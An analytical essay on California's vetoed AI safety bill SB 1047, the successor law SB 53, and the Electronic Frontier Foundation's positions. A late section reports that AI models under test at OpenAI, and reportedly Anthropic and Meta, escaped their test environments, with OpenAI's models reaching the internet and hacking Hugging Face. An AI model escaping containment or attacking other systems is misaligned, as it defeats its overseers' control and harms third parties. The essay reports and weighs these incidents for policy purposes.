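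The example also supports the case for regulation. If someone can cheaply remove a model's safeguards, the developer should judge how dangerous the model would be without them before publishing its weights, because it cannot recall the weights afterward. Open-source advocates were right that requiring this would have made some releases harder to justify, but the bill was meant to do that for models that could help cause mass casualties.

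Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, still had objections in August, as did the research group EleutherAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. In a letter to Wiener dated August 8, they wrote that the "reasonable assurance" standard was too open-ended and that developers could not responsibly certify how modified copies would behave (Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, 2024). They compared an AI model to a word processor, whose maker cannot guarantee that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They also thought the bill defined open source too narrowly, because many developers publish their models with some restrictions on use.

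Wiener's amendments a week later dropped the "reasonable assurance" standard. Mozilla welcomed many of the changes but still asked Newsom to consider the harm to open source. It worried that the Board of Frontier Models could set the computing thresholds without being required to raise them as models proved safe.

EFF did not sign the August letter and is not known to have signed any other joint letter on SB 1047, but it separately reached a similar conclusion on some of the same grounds. It has since defended open-source developers in a letter opposing AB 412, a California bill on AI and copyright. EFF (2026) objected that an exemption for universities and governments did not cover "open-source experimentation".

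### Opponents and supporters

Meta had the most obvious commercial interest in the open-source argument, because it gives away its Llama models. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports Meta's claim that developers would stop releasing models openly if they feared being held responsible for every use. Startups that could not afford to train large models would then have lost a free alternative. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if SB 1047 passed, open models from overseas, probably China, would overtake American ones within a year. The best open-weight models now come from China, even though the bill never became law.

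Wiener replied that he supported open source. He told MLex (*Controversial California AI safety bill*, 2024) that developers would not be responsible once someone had changed a model so much that it was effectively a different one. He was right about extensive changes, but developers would still have been responsible after the cheap fine-tuning that worried the Assembly committee's staff.

Other large companies and trade associations objected mainly to cost and liability. Google warned that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the state should regulate risky uses of AI instead of the technology itself. OpenAI wanted federal rules, but Wiener said he had no confidence that the federal government would act. Chamber of Progress claimed that the bill would entrench the largest AI companies, although some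 of those companies were among its strongest opponents.

Some academics made similar arguments. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, called the bill an attack on open source. He too wanted legislators to regulate applications. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, argued that the bill would hurt academic research and open-source development.

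Several Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* reports that Ro Khanna, Zoe Lofgren and six colleagues warned Newsom that companies might leave California or stop releasing models there. In a letter to the speaker of the Assembly, the House Science Committee Democrats called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge". The bill's supporters answered in *Setting the Record Straight* that many leading companies had already promised the White House to do much of what SB 1047 required. This is a good reply to the claim that the requirements were impossible, but a company takes on much less risk with a voluntary promise than with a legal duty.

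The critic closest to EFF was Alex Hanna, head of research at the non-profit Distributed AI Research. She told KQED that legislators had paid too much attention to existential risk and too little to discrimination, and that she would rather they consider banning face recognition in criminal investigations. AB 2930, a bill against AI discrimination, failed that year after a Senate committee narrowed it to employment and Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and nearly 100 companies in other industries lobbied against it. That opposition and the narrowing explain its failure better than any distraction caused by SB 1047. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, which lobbied for AB 2930, called the passage of SB 1047 important progress, so people could care about present harms and support both bills.

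Supporters had different reasons too. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund stressed catastrophic risks, as did the highly influential AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice said the bill would hold AI companies to the same standards as makers of other products. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and accused it of breaking its own safety rules, valued the bill's protection for whistleblowers. SEIU California, a large labour union, registered its support in June. Some people who wanted regulation were unhappy with the August amendments, and Tech Policy Press' *California SB 1047 Watchdog or Lapdog* said the changes had effectively erased the bill's enforcement. This was an exaggeration, because the Attorney General could still sue over an imminent threat to public safety.

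Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started from a position much like EFF's. In July it offered to support SB 1047 if Wiener amended it, and one of its main requests was to remove the Frontier Model Division. Wiener removed the division in August. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but did not endorse it. EFF had asked for a much larger change, which Wiener was unlikely to make.

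## Why did Newsom veto the bill, and what followed?

Newsom wrote that he vetoed SB 1047 because it singled out AI models by their size and cost instead of by the risks they posed. He shared EFF's interest in how people use AI, but he thought California should act before a catastrophe happened, and EFF considered that a distraction. No known source shows that EFF influenced him. A year later he signed SB 53, a weaker law with the same computing threshold.

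The bill had broad support in the legislature, though less by the end. LegiScan's *Votes* shows that the Senate first passed it 32 to 1 on May 21, 2024, and agreed to the Assembly's changes 30 to 9 in August. Opposition grew even though Wiener had softened most of the bill between the two votes. The most likely reason is a summer of lobbying by technology companies.

### The veto message

Newsom objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to cover. In his veto message of September 29, published by the Office of the Governor of California, he warned that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security". He said smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, or more so.

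He also objected that the bill took no account of where a system was used, whether it made critical decisions, or whether it handled sensitive data. The bill would have covered a large model that answered customers' questions but not a small one that helped run an electrical grid. Newsom said any rules should be based on evidence about what AI systems can do and how fast they are changing. He cited the US AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks and state agencies' studies of threats to infrastructure.

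But Newsom accepted the bill's purpose. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and bad actors must face severe consequences. He also thought California might be right to act alone if Congress did nothing.

Wiener complained in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that Newsom had criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He also said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill. Zvi Mowshowitz did not believe Newsom's explanation. He argued that Newsom would have been even less likely to sign a bill that also covered small models, and he suspected the real reason was industry lobbying, worry about innovation or Newsom's presidential ambitions.

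These critics had wanted the bill to pass and were guessing at Newsom's motives, but SB 53 gives their suspicion some support. Newsom signed SB 53 even though, like SB 1047, it selects models by computing power, regardless of whether they are used in high-risk settings. He may have minded the threshold less because the duties attached to it were lighter. Still, the way SB 1047 selected models can't have been enough on its own to make a bill unacceptable to him.

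### Where Newsom and EFF agreed

Newsom and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) were closest on regulating how AI is used. After the veto, EFF urged legislators to consider "regulation that focuses on real-world harms". Newsom likewise contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the 30 days before the veto. But Newsom praised the legislature's proposals on deepfakes and threats to democracy, while EFF thought that year's two election deepfake laws probably violated the First Amendment.

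EFF had feared in March that only the richest companies would be able to comply, so it thought the bill would burden too many developers. Newsom, by contrast, thought the bill covered too few models.

EFF and Newsom differed most over catastrophic risk. Newsom wanted a better law to address it, while EFF wanted legislators to turn to other subjects. Newsom's demand for evidence was closer to EFF's view, since both doubted that anyone knew enough to write SB 1047's rules, but he saw this as a reason to study the danger and then regulate it.

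In his veto message, Newsom did not mention EFF's other objections, which concerned vague definitions, self-certification and customer records. He also did not mention CalCompute.

Newsom's other decisions that autumn also suggest EFF had little influence over him. He vetoed AB 3048, an EFF-backed bill that would have required browsers to help people use their privacy rights. He signed the two deepfake laws, two bills that loosened privacy rules for state databases, and SB 976, a law on "addictive" social media features that EFF expected to harm both privacy and speech.

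EFF did not claim credit for the veto either. In its October post, EFF wrote that it had "worked with dozens of organizations" to defeat a face recognition bill and had "worked to oppose and defeat" a bill that would have helped data brokers. It wrote only that it had opposed SB 1047 and that Newsom had vetoed it. When EFF reviewed its work in state legislatures at the end of 2024, it named the other three bills whose defeat it had celebrated in October, but not SB 1047.

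### What happened to the computing threshold

Newsom's objection to the size test looks stronger in late 2026 than it did at the time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Under the final text of SB 1047, Anthropic would have had no safety duties for these models.

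An anonymous poster on the forum LessWrong, in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), reports Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows a model's initial training. But the claim covers only "most" models, and another commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's largest could still have exceeded 10^26.

Newsom was worried about small, specialised models, so he only partly predicted what happened with the Claude models, which are general-purpose systems that became more capable without a matching increase in computing power. Kaplan attributes the gains to better algorithms.

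The March version of SB 1047 partly addressed this problem with an alternative test, similar performance on benchmarks, which would probably have covered many of the 2026 Claude models. Legislators had removed that test by August. A fixed number is easier for a developer to apply than a judgement about similar performance, but it goes out of date faster.

Newsom's veto message did not mention that the final bill provided for updates. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required the Government Operations Agency to revise the computing threshold by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, so that it covered models posing a significant risk of critical harm. The threshold of 10^26 could therefore have stood throughout 2026.

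Even then, lowering the computing threshold might not have helped much, because the agency had no power to lower the $100 million cost test, which would only have risen with inflation. A model trained with exactly 10^26 operations reaches $100 million if computing costs $1 for every 10^18 operations. A model trained with half as many operations reaches it only if computing costs twice as much. As computing gets cheaper, the cost test excludes more models, even if the agency lowers the computing threshold. The cost test had been Wiener's main protection for small companies, so fixing the problem would have meant reopening one of his most important concessions.

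Anthropic now wants a lower training-compute threshold. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company described 10^26 FLOPs as a starting point when it backed SB 53 and has proposed 10^25 since June 2026. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because he believes it trains its models more efficiently. He also wants regulators to look at what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, which is close to what Newsom asked for in 2024.

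### From the working group to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that three academics would help develop new guardrails for AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Tino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Li had opposed SB 1047, which made her an awkward choice for anyone who wanted a similar bill. Fortune (2024) noted that her AI startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million.

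The group nevertheless gave Wiener much of what he needed. In its final report, published in June 2025, it recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and report serious incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers. It also favoured checks by outside experts.

Wiener had already introduced SB 53 at the start of 2025, when it contained little besides whistleblower protections and CalCompute. That version was close to the bill EFF had asked for in March 2024. In July he added a requirement that the largest AI companies disclose their safety practices, and he credited the working group's "trust, but verify" approach in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

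Legislators then narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. According to an analysis by California State Assembly staff, they dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold at which companies would face the law's main duties, which is now $500 million a year. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025), Jason Winshell of the San Francisco Public Press attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

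| | SB 1047 (final text, vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Developers publish a redacted protocol and must take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Large developers publish a safety framework and must follow it |
| Incident reports | To the Attorney General within 72 hours | To the state's emergency services office within 15 days; within 24 hours to the authorities if there is imminent danger |
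| Whistleblowers | Employees, including some contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees whose work concerns the most serious safety risks |
| Penalties | Up to 10%, then 30%, of the cost of training computing power, only after harm or imminent risk | Up to $1 million per violation, with no need to show harm |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Shutdown | Developers and cluster operators must be able to shut models down | No requirement |
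| CalCompute | A consortium plans it, if the budget provides money | The same |

The maximum penalty for a first violation of SB 1047 would have been at least $10 million, ten times SB 53's limit, because every model that met the bill's main test would have cost more than $100 million to train. But SB 53 lets the Attorney General fine a developer merely for failing to publish its safety plan, which SB 1047 would not have allowed.

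Winshell reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that late amendments also restricted who could use the whistleblower protections. SB 1047 would have let employees report dangerous models even if they were too small for the rest of the bill to cover. That provision might have mattered, given what Kaplan has since disclosed.

SB 53 avoids several of EFF's complaints. It has no know-your-customer rule. It also doesn't require a shutdown capability or ban the release of risky models, which removes most of the reason for EFF's fear of government control. Its definition of catastrophic risk replaces SB 1047's open-ended reference to harms "of comparable severity" with a minimum of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a short list of causes. Its main duties apply only to companies with large revenues, so small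 developers have little to fear from it.

EFF's complaint about self-certification applies more strongly to SB 53 than to SB 1047, the bill it opposed. Under SB 53, a company writes its own framework and judges its own models, and no outside auditor has to check the results. Like SB 1047, SB 53 is about catastrophes. The California Legislature again asked for a consortium to draw up a plan for CalCompute, this time by January 2027, and again without guaranteeing any money.

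It is unclear whether EFF took a position on SB 53.

### A test of the narrower law

SB 53's first serious test came within a year, in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes a few days later. None of these incidents triggered SB 53's disclosure rules, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, and the public learned of OpenAI's incident because the company chose to reveal it.

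The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). McCandlish blamed the gap on reliance on the 10^26 threshold, according to IT之家. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models that are still in training or evaluation. Its proposal would require developers to watch for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose that company's confidential information.

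Wiener said that settling for the narrower law had been a mistake, and he has a reasonable case. SB 1047's reporting rule covered models that acted on their own in ways that increased the risk of a critical harm, even if the models were unreleased and no one had been hurt. An escape followed by a break-in at another company would arguably have qualified. But SB 1047 would have covered the incident only if the models met the bill's computing and cost thresholds, so the wider definition might have made no difference.

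The incident also counts against EFF's description of rogue machines as a speculative concern. Two models broke out of a test and attacked a real company, though that is far from taking over the world. California could still go to court without SB 1047. In November its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that poor safeguards had led to the hack, as CalMatters reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). But SB 1047's supporters had wanted rules that would prevent such damage before a lawsuit was needed.

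### EFF's later positions on AI

EFF has taken a similar approach to AB 412, which it still opposed in June 2026. The bill would require AI developers to tell copyright owners whether their works were used in training. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chaired the June 2024 hearing on SB 1047. As with SB 1047, EFF is concerned about developers without the resources of a large company.

AB 412 deals with a current dispute between artists and AI companies, not a future catastrophe. So when EFF calls for laws on "real-world harms," it is naming the subjects it thinks legislators should take up, without promising to support the bills they write.

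EFF's view on whether Congress should override state AI laws is harder to establish. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. It is unclear whether EFF has taken a position on that draft or on the frontier AI bills before Congress in late 2026. At the end of 2024, EFF expected state legislators to remain "leading voices" on its issues while Congress was deadlocked, and said it would keep working with them. That suggests it would be wary of a broad federal override, but it doesn't show whether EFF would want to protect SB 53 or any other particular state AI law.
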